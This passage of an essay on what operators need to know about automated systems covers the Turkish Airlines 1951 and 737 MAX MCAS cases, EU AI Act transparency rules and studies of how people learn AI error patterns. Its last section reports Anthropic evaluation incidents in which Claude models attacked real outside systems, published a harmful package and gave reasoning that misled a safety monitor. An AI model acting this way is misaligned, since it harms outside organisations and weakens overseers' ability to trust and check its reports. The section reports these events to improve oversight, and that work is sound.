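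The operations manual listed the autothrottle's modes but did not mention which altimeter it used. According to the manual, the autothrottle holds the selected speed in this kind of descent, and "RETARD" gives way to a mode with protection against low speed. Neither was true in retard flare. Dekker also looked at another approved training organisation's course, which had a multiple-choice exam question about what happens when the first officer's altimeter is inoperative. The correct answer was that pilots should not use the right autopilot. A student could easily infer that an altimeter fault affects only the equipment on its own side.

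A Boeing pre-departure guide came close to giving the necessary warning. Since 2004, it had told crews not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. This crew had no reason to open it, because nobody had reported a fault before take-off. Boeing told the Dutch Safety Board that it had no equivalent in-flight checklist because such a checklist has to start from a clear alert, and because switching systems off would deprive pilots of backup equipment. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the information, but thought Boeing should have told pilots in 2004, when it reviewed two incidents in which autothrottles entered retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet and concluded that pilots had enough warning to step in.

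Knowing which input a system uses for each function can matter more to an operator than knowing its algorithm. The autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying, and a reading below 27 feet could make it cut the power. Without knowing this, even a pilot who fully understood how the autothrottle calculated thrust could have missed the danger. A pilot who did know it would have had reason to treat the minus 8 on the captain's display as a warning about the engines.

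Interviews with 737 pilots would probably not have revealed the connection, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned it. The list of inputs also has to be accurate for the particular machine the operator is using. After the accident, Boeing announced that the autothrottle worked this way on "some" 737s, and Dekker points out that pilots could not tell whether the one they were flying was among them.

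The crew could also have saved the flight without knowing more about the system. The pilot of an earlier flight with the same fault had switched off both the autopilot and the autothrottle and flown by hand, without a confirmed diagnosis. The airline's rules required the crew of Flight 1951 to abandon the landing at 1,000 feet because they had not finished their checks. The frame of the speed indicator also flashed for several seconds before the column shook. The Dutch Safety Board counts the failure to monitor speed among the causes. Dekker puts more weight on research showing how hard it is to notice that something has failed to change, especially after it has behaved as expected for a minute. Knowing the altimeter's role would have helped with this too, because it would have given the pilots a reason to watch the speed.

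### How much detail is enough

The 737's manuals encouraged a useful simplification, that each altimeter serves the equipment on its own side. This was easy to remember and correct for the autopilots, but wrong for the autothrottle, because the aircraft had only one. Anyone who writes a simplified account for operators should carefully examine parts that several functions share, since a description of separate, duplicated systems is likely to leave them out.

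Experience doesn't reliably correct this kind of simplification. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. Dekker cites 1989 research by Feltovich and others, which found that people who learn a system in separate pieces tend to miss how the pieces interact, and may resist a more complex account once the simple one has proved useful. Pilots also had no occasion to discover the link between the left altimeter and the autothrottle during uneventful flights.

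Some would give operators only a short list of the system's limits, covering when to distrust it and what to do then. Operators have little time, particularly in an emergency, and a short list is easier to learn and to keep up to date. It can also come directly from tests, which matters for machine-learning models whose inner workings even their developers cannot explain well. A nurse who knows that a model performs badly on patients with poor circulation can use that information without knowing the reason. Operators can miss important information in longer documents, and US aviation regulators complained in 1996 that information about cockpit automation was scattered through several volumes.

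The argument for explaining the mechanism more fully is that a list of limits covers only the failures that someone has foreseen and thought worth including. Charles Billings, a researcher on cockpit automation whom Dekker quotes, argued in 1996 that designers cannot always predict how complex digital systems will fail, so pilots need to understand how and why the automation works as it does. An operator who understands the mechanism can work out what to expect in an unlisted case. Flight 1951 supports this, because Boeing knew of the failure and had judged that pilots could cope without being told about it.

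But the case doesn't support teaching operators everything, because the missing knowledge would have fitted into two sentences. A reasonable compromise is to explain fully how inputs reach each function and what happens when they fail, and to describe how each function calculates its output mainly in terms of its limits. Engineers can keep the remaining detail where operators can look it up.

Whoever approves the account can test it by taking each input in turn and asking operators what would happen if the reading were wrong but looked normal. Operators should be able to tell from the account which functions would go wrong, what they would notice first and what they should do. The account is too short if they cannot, but it can leave out any detail that would never change whether they accept, check, override or stop. If the system changes its own inputs, operators also need to know which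 inputs can change and how they will find out. A display can give them some of this information as they work, if the designers know it is needed.

### What law and official policy require

The European Union's AI Act has fairly detailed rules on what people must understand about "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and policing. Three of its articles divide responsibility for this between the provider, who supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

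Article 13 is the most specific of the three. It requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, changes the provider has planned in advance, and the arrangements for human oversight. Providers have to specify the input data only where appropriate. A known sensor fault might well count as a circumstance that affects accuracy, but the article does not expressly require providers to state which input drives which function.

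Article 14 requires the system's design to enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system. These requirements correspond closely to the decisions to accept, check, override and stop, but the article doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system or how to test their understanding.

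Article 26 is the least specific about the knowledge required. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but each deployer has to work out what is necessary. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. All three articles are in those sections. The new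 dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay also allows time for technical standards, which will set out how providers can comply and may supply some of the missing detail.

Providers and deployers of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, must already take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who work with the systems, but the wording does not specify what any particular operator should know. Articles 13, 14 and 26 largely do not apply to aircraft like the 737, because the EU regulates aircraft under its aviation law.

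The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Training and doctrine must help operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works in realistic conditions, including its capabilities and limits.

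The directive sets fairly specific requirements for the interface, which resemble observability and directability, but it is much less specific about what operators must know. It doesn't define an appropriate level of judgment, and it has no list of facts like the one in Article 13, so each weapons programme has to decide what its operators should learn.

A buyer who wants more than these rules guarantee can ask for it in the contract. The most useful addition would be a table listing every input, the functions that use it, and what each function does when the input is wrong but looks normal. The contract should require the supplier to update the table whenever this information changes.

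## Teaching operators where the system fails

A table of inputs shows an operator which functions a bad reading will affect, but much less about errors that arise when every reading is correct. The nurse knows about one such error because the score is simple enough for someone to work out that it ranks patients on beta-blockers too low. Often nobody can work out where a machine-learning model will fail, so operators have to learn its error boundary from cases.

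### The Marvin game

Much of what researchers know about this kind of learning starts from a computer game described in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk played on an imaginary assembly line, where an AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each object as defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, so a player who accepted every recommendation would have earned nothing if Marvin was right 80% of the time.

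Players could not judge the objects themselves, because the game generated the rule for defects at random. They could do well only by working out which objects Marvin got wrong. In one version, Marvin misjudged every small circle and nothing else.

One player in that version learned in stages when to override Marvin. After a wrong decision about a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on small red circles. But colour was irrelevant, and she made several wrong decisions about small blue circles before she learned to override those as well. She then got another small red circle wrong. After that she treated all small circles alike and played perfectly. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

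A player can also guess too broadly, for example by deciding that Marvin fails on all small objects. In the game this costs only 4 cents in missed earnings on each small square, whereas guessing too narrowly loses 16 cents on each small blue circle. But outside the game a broad guess may last longer than a narrow one. A nurse who ignores the ranking for every elderly patient, when it fails only for those on beta-blockers, seldom finds out how often it would have been right.

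On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless ones, so the results probably overstate how well an ordinary group would learn. The game also gave clear feedback after every decision, which few jobs do.

### What made the errors learnable

Players scored higher when Marvin's errors fell on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they fell on two, such as red squares and small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because each mistake then had more possible explanations. With a single combination, scores rose as it became more specific and covered fewer objects, even though its description grew longer. For example, errors on small red circles did less harm than errors on all circles.

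Players also learned more easily when Marvin's errors were consistent. In some versions, Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the description, but on 85% or 70% of them instead of all. Players still improved with time, though they found the pattern harder to learn. In another version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the proportion of players who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout. When a system sometimes fails outside the conditions where it is known to fail, the operator cannot tell whether her understanding of it is wrong or she was just unlucky.

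Errors that follow a rule can also look random to an operator who can't see what the rule depends on. Suppose the adaptive form of the ward software goes wrong whenever a doctor uses a certain abbreviation in the notes. A nurse who sees only the ranking will think the failures are random. Training won't help her until somebody identifies the abbreviation and the display shows it.

Before operator training starts, a buyer choosing between two about equally accurate models can pick the one with more consistent errors, as Bansal and colleagues advise. They also argue that giving up a little accuracy for consistency can improve the team's performance. That is plausible, but a game with coloured shapes cannot show how much accuracy a hospital should give up.

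### Why language models and adaptive systems are harder

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, accepts almost any text as input, so its users have no short list of input features to watch for signs of likely failure. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, notes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one in ways that are hard to foresee. Users also can't safely predict failures from how hard a task is for people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading models that perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

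*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divides the errors of AI models into a systematic part and an inconsistent part. Operators can learn to anticipate only the systematic part, so even well-trained operators need some way of checking the output.

When a team of AI agents makes a mistake, someone who sees only the final result may learn to distrust the wrong agent, because errors can spread from one agent to another. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 Microsoft developers who worked with such teams. They identified this spread of errors as a problem, along with agents that fell into unproductive loops.

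Operators may be unable to learn where an adaptive system fails, even if its errors are simple and consistent at any given moment, because those errors change. The Marvin player needed about 45 objects to learn a rule with two features. If the ward software changed models every 20 patients, a nurse who learned at that speed would not have time to learn one model's errors before the next model replaced it.

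People judge where a system will fail by generalising from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. When they did revise it, they reasoned much as they would about a person. For example, a success at one puzzle raised their estimate for a similar one.

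The models often did not perform as people expected. Llama-2, a 2023 model, tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed another with nearly the same wording. Current models would probably solve both, but people may well still generalise in the same way.

A more capable model can serve its users worse. In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not simpler single-variable calculus. After a few trials, a user gives the first model only arithmetic questions and the second an equal number of questions in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model answers every question correctly, while the second gets only two thirds right, even though it can do everything the first can.

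The study's data weakly support this. GPT-4 ranked first of eight models at matching people's expectations when a user required 50% confidence before relying on a model, and last when the user required 99%. But at 99% the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from zero to one, and they came from a statistical model of people's beliefs.

### First impressions and slow corrections

Operators usually have expectations about the system before training begins. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The third of participants who never learned the true scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and a human partner by only 0.8. Across the study, people also expected the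 AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. A new operator may therefore start with little sense of where the system fails.

The other participants saw the true scores after each set. They revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. The slowdown could mean that their estimates were nearing the true scores, so it isn't good evidence of stubbornness.

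Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested for stubbornness directly. Their 240 participants did ten items in each of three tasks with what appeared to be one AI assistant. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time for checking grammar, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. On each item, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

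The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. They worked out how firmly each participant held a belief about the AI's accuracy by asking how much a single right or wrong answer would change it. If someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers, one wrong answer should lower her estimate by 80 divided by 10, or 8 points, to 72%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave the estimate at 76%. They therefore changed their minds less than their own forecasts implied.

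Participants also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. An estimate that was 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting estimate about 3 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since people had reason to think that an assistant's performance at grammar is some evidence of its performance elsewhere. Here the inference misled them, which mattered because their beliefs strongly influenced whether they let the AI answer. The experiment concerns beliefs about accuracy on a whole task, so it doesn't show how people learn which sentences a grammar checker misjudges.

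Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that people reacted only weakly to errors. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstrations, and who cared only about the average return, would have bid 45, 35 and 25. Having to write their own instructions for the tool may explain why participants bid so little, but it doesn't fully explain why bids were only 6 cents lower after five failures than after one.

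Some participants saw the system fail only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they are more surprising, but found no significant difference. They suggest that people may respond to how clearly they can see the error pattern, whether or not they expected it. That would help trainers, who can make a strange pattern clear more easily than they can make it normal, but the experiment did not vary clarity. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors study, notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI errors.

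After a system fails, people may revise their view of it too little and still apply the revision too widely. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalise further from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. A trainer who opens with a spectacular failure may therefore teach operators to distrust the whole system, or even other systems. The case for opening with failures is not clear either, since an earlier experiment described by Kelly and colleagues found that people whose first impression of an AI was good later predicted its performance more accurately. The safest opening is probably a fair sample of the system's work, with successes and failures in roughly their true proportions.

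### Four ways to teach an error boundary

The Marvin players learned by **practice with feedback**. This method needs no prior knowledge of the system's faults and can reveal faults the supplier has missed, but it is slow when errors are rare. If the ranking fails for one patient in fifty, the nurse may have to see several failures, and so well over a hundred patients, to find the pattern. A written log would help, since the Marvin player forgot part of what she had learned. Bansal and colleagues suggest a scratchpad that records and summarises errors as they occur.

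Written descriptions of a system's faults are quicker if somebody already knows the faults. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions on 225 people, 25 for each combination of task and condition. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, working alone, with an AI, or with an AI plus descriptions. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items but only 40% and 20% of the items in two problem groups, such as two easily confused woodpeckers. Participants given descriptions saw a sentence about the AI's poor record whenever an item from a problem group came up.

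On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone. They did not on the satellite images, which people already classified well unaided. They did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without descriptions in any of the three tasks. The best result was on the two woodpecker species. People could tell them apart by themselves, did worse when they had only the AI's answer, and recovered when the description warned them. On the reviews, the descriptions didn't help people correct the AI's errors. The gain came mainly from ordinary items, on which people relied more on the AI. Knowing that a review tool fails on short reviews doesn't help someone who also can't spot a fake short review.

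In that experiment, the software matched each description to the right items. An operator who has read a list of faults during training must do the matching herself. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that after people learned about a language model's failure patterns, they anticipated its failures better in 10 subjects and worse in 4. They apparently did worse because they applied some descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A description such as "unreliable on questions that need several steps" is much easier to misapply than "unreliable on reviews of under 50 words".

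Examples can show operators where a description of the system's failures applies. Cabrera and colleagues mention a method by Mozannar and others that teaches people with groups of similar cases found around a model's failures. The examples need to include similar cases that the system gets right. A trainer who knew Marvin's rule could have shown the player a small red circle, a small blue circle and a small square, and told her that Marvin fails only on the circles. That would have ruled out both the narrow guess about colour and the broad guess about size. But a trainer who doesn't know the rule may choose examples that suggest a wrong one.

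**Simulator sessions with injected faults** are the most expensive of the four, but they let operators experience rare or dangerous failures safely and practise responding to them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the idea in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not always thoroughly enough. The experiment was too small to settle how many faults to inject or how long the effect lasts.

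Warnings alone also have some value. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting, in which warnings made people who worked with a biased AI less likely to adopt its bias. But operators can't learn from a general warning which cases to check. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes research that found that a good AI and brief training were not enough for safety. The researchers recommend testing people and the algorithm together when the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly.

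These methods work best in combination, because each makes up for a weakness in another. Descriptions save time on known faults, examples show where the descriptions apply, simulation covers rare faults, and practice may reveal faults nobody knew about. Every method except practice depends on somebody knowing about the fault and passing that knowledge on.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each plane, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

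Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It read the angle between the nose and the airflow from one of the aircraft's two sensors and, if the angle was too high, moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. It would almost never operate in normal flight, so pilots could not have learned about it from experience.

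Pilots could not have read about MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that could automatically push the plane's nose down, in their operations manual. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020), Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in March 2016 to let it leave MCAS out, and the FAA agreed. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training.

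Boeing assumed that if MCAS misfired, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabilizer", a fault they already had a checklist for, and switch off the electric motor that moves the tail. It expected them to react within about four seconds. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

MCAS also behaved differently from the classic runaway that pilots had trained for, in which the tail keeps moving. MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches on the control column, then started again five seconds later. The false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and messages about speed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests for its safety assessment had moved the tail without failing the sensor. The test pilots therefore never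 faced the other alarms that the same fault would cause. Anyone who injects faults into a training session could make the same mistake if they simulate a fault's effect without its cause.

In its final report on Flight 610, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as one of the factors that contributed to the crash. The crew of the same aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, so knowing about MCAS was not strictly necessary for survival. But they left important details out of the maintenance log, including the continuous stall warning and the checklist they had used, so the Flight 610 crew did not learn from their experience.

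After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the symptoms and repeated the instruction to switch off the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but they had left the engines at high power, and at that speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The US safety board agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Either way, a written warning did not prepare them for the alarms, speed and physical force involved. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training for pilots and changes to MCAS itself, including a comparison of both sensors.

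Instructors could not have made up for the missing pages, because they work from the same manuals as their pupils. An approver therefore has to check that the training material covers every function that can act, including those the supplier expects never to operate. The approver can use the contract's table of inputs and functions as a checklist.

### A short training sequence

For a system like the ward software, a workable sequence might be:

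1. Ask operators to predict how the system will handle a dozen varied cases, and to say why. This brings out the picture they already have.
2. Show them the true results, with successes and failures in realistic proportions.
3. Describe the few failures that are common or dangerous. Say how to recognise each one and what to do about it.
4. Illustrate each failure with examples, including similar cases that the system gets right.
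5. Let operators practise on new cases with immediate feedback, and have them write down where they now think the system fails.
6. Run a simulated shift with injected faults and all the alarms that would accompany them. Include one fault that nobody has described.

The trainer can also compare later answers with the cases from the first step. If the system is adaptive, operators need to repeat at least the last two steps when it changes.

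Several signs suggest that the training has failed. Some operators generalize too little and override the system only in cases that closely match the training examples. Others generalize too much, for example by checking every patient over 70 because the system once misjudged a patient of 75. An operator who checks the system equally often where it is reliable and where it isn't has probably learned only how much to trust it overall. Operators who can recite the list of faults but can't say which one applies to the current patient need more examples, not a longer list. If well-trained operators keep giving different accounts of where the system fails, and none of the accounts predicts its next errors, the errors may have no pattern that a person can learn. More training is then unlikely to help, and the hospital should change the system or check its output another way.

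## Giving the system a model of the task and of the people

Training improves only the operator's half of a shared mental model. The system also acts on a model of the work, which may omit things a colleague would know without being told. If the adaptive ward software has no record that the doctor is in the middle of a resuscitation, or that the nurse has just checked the top-ranked patient and found a slipped clip, it will page the doctor anyway.

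*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* therefore describes a two-way relationship in which people form models of the team and the artificial agents need models of it too. In a machine, such a model consists of stored facts, rules and estimates, and these contents matter more than whether the model should be called "mental".

### What the system has to represent

| Content | In the ward software | If it is missing or wrong |
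|---|---|---|
| Goals | Get a doctor to the patients who need one soonest | The software ranks patients by something easier to predict, such as transfer to intensive care |
| Roles | The nurse sets priorities, the doctor treats, and a technician replaces sensors | It pages the doctor about a broken sensor |
| Permissions | It may page the doctor but may not order a treatment | It does whatever its connections to other hospital software allow |
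| State of the work | The doctor has seen bed 9, and a page about bed 4 is unanswered | It sends the same page twice, or assumes that someone has dealt with bed 4 |
| What people know and will do | The nurse has opened the chart for bed 4, so she has probably seen the low reading | It interrupts her with old news, or leaves out something she needs |

People can write down the goals, roles and permissions, and other hospital software can supply much of the state of the work. The system can only estimate what people know, because it has to infer this from what they do. For example, it can't be sure that a nurse who opened a chart knows the patient's condition, because the nurse may have been looking for a phone number.

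### When two models count as shared

A nurse's model of a ward is in her memory and a software system's is in a database, so the two can't be compared directly. *Shared mental models* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen, 2011) avoids this problem with a functional definition, under which two models are shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to the same questions, regardless of their internal form.

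Suppose we compare a nurse's model with the software's on four questions: whether the doctor has seen bed 9, who can cancel a page, whether the ranking currently uses the oxygen reading from bed 4, and what happens if nobody answers a page within five minutes. If the models differ only on the oxygen reading, they are shared on three of the four questions, and that difference is what needs fixing.

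The score depends heavily on who chooses the questions, since a designer could raise it by adding easy ones. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* that some parts of a team's model matter more than others, depending on the circumstances. A sensible list would contain only questions where disagreement could lead someone to act wrongly. It would leave out how the software calculates a score, for example, just as a fighter pilot need not understand the radar in detail. The definition also counts two identical wrong answers as shared, so someone still has to check the answers against conditions on the ward.

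### Robots with a common memory

In 2020, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested robots that held their half of the model as statements in formal logic. Their study, *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, used a framework that members of the group had published in 2017. It has places for each team member's abilities, the state of the members and tasks, their obligations, the activities they can carry out, and their roles. One statement might record that robot R1 can monitor a certain part of a spacecraft, and another that the human, H, is R1's superior. Rules then draw conclusions from the statements. The rule for commands, slightly simplified, is:

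Proposes(H, R1, goal) and Superior(H, R1) and Available-For(R1, goal) ⇒ Accepts(R1, H, goal)

If the human outranks the robot and proposes a goal the robot can pursue, the robot accepts it, even if it has to abandon something it had started by itself.

The 36 participants each played an astronaut in a virtual spacecraft with two robots. A rover on the planet below announced a landmark every minute, and the participant marked it on a map. Meanwhile, fuel tubes on board kept getting damaged. The participant had to find and switch off a damaged tube, and a robot then repaired it, because only robots could enter the "radioactive" corridors. For some participants, the robots shared a knowledge base, so whatever one recorded was available to the other. For the rest, each robot had its own. The robots could not talk to each other in either case.

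Teams whose robots had the common knowledge base performed significantly better. Gervits and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that fully autonomous robots can use shared mental models to improve a team's performance. But the robots shared knowledge with each other, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the system did not represent the human's knowledge or goals. They also did not measure the human's mental model. Their survey after the task covered workload, situation awareness and attitudes to the robots. Two robots that pool their records could well do better without any change in how the person understands them. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving machines a common record of the work, but little evidence about whether people and machines came to expect the same things.

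### Language models and common ground

People can describe a task to a language model in ordinary sentences instead of formal logic. Many programmers do this for coding agents with a context file, which the agent reads before it starts and which records the project's layout and rules. Such a file can go out of date, and nobody can foresee everything it should contain. People who work together fill the gaps as they go by asking what the other meant and confirming that they have understood. This builds what linguists call common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation both know or assume and are aware that they share.

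Language models ask for clarification less often than people do and show little initiative in establishing that both sides have understood, according to analyses by Shaikh and others cited in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026).

Their own benchmark adapts a puzzle from research on human pairs. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces, and a Worker has 24 similar-looking pieces to choose from. They communicate only by typing. Forty people each solved a series of puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. For half the pairs, the Helper could also see the Worker's progress.

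Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the Worker's progress. Earlier studies found that when human pairs lose that view, they compensate by asking more questions and making more corrections. The pairs in this study did so less. One participant asked the AI Helper "is that right?" after placing a piece. It replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. Another participant had to tell the AI Worker to rotate a piece, then repeat the correction in the next puzzle. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles.

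The people adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. The model referred to pieces by identification numbers from its own software, and some participants began to use the numbers too, even though they then had to remember or look up which piece was which. The study can't show how language models in general behave, because it had only ten people for each combination of role and view and tested only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken. It does suggest a simple test for buyers, who can correct a system once and see whether the correction lasts.

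A system needs examples to estimate what a partner is thinking, but most records of teamwork contain only what people said and did. For *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also collected people's own accounts of their thinking, from 25 pairs working on a map task. In each pair, a Guide with a marked route described it by text message to a Follower, who drew it on a map that didn't show the route. Afterwards, the participants reviewed their 2,987 actions and recorded why they had taken each one, what they thought their partner intended and how clear the team's goal was. They had also answered brief questions during the task to help them remember.

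Six language models then tried to predict the participants' actions and answers. They were worst at predicting people's own reasons. For the Guides, every model chose the right reason from six categories only 23% to 33% of the time. The models were better at predicting what Followers thought of their partner, with 67% to 84% accuracy. But a model that always answered that the partner had understood and agreed might have scored nearly as well, because people in the test sessions made that judgment 65% of the time on average.

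Knowing the person's state of mind also helped only slightly. When the Guide could see the drawing, GPT-5.5 correctly predicted the type of a Follower's next action 56% of the time, and 58% when it was also given the Follower's own account of what they were thinking. For now, a system that needs to know whether the nurse has seen a reading would do better to ask her than to infer it.

### A false belief that people and machine shared

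Giving a system a false description of its situation can do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected.

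According to Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew that they could reach the outside world. On the functional definition, the people and the machine therefore started with perfectly shared models on the point that mattered most, since both would have said that nothing in the test could reach it. Because the instructions matched what everyone believed, nobody had a reason to check them against the network.

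Once a test was running, no person was watching the evidence the model encountered. Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 outside computers installed it. Throughout, its written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and they attributed 79% of it to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly attributed evidence to real systems at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It suggests one possible source is that much of the models' training takes place in simulations, which may lead them to assume they are in another one when in doubt.

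Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the site was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated site to use instead.

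Claude Opus 4.7 had a different gap. It had an accurate picture of the state of the work, but none of its instructions specified which systems it was allowed to attack. It recognised that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, a record showing that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model went on to interact with it from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

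Stating permissions once may not be enough. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then. Designers of agents that work for hours should therefore repeat the limits close to any risky action or enforce them outside the model.

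The models also needed a way to report that something was wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration blocked the command. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into an outside system. An internal research model also lost its target and then attacked a real company, though it stopped when it recognised what the company was. When Anthropic replayed the loss of the target and added an option to give up without penalty, the model chose that option every time.

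In July, Anthropic described the events as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it thought had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A system's account of how it understands its situation is useful evidence, but a supervisor needs to check it against what the system does.

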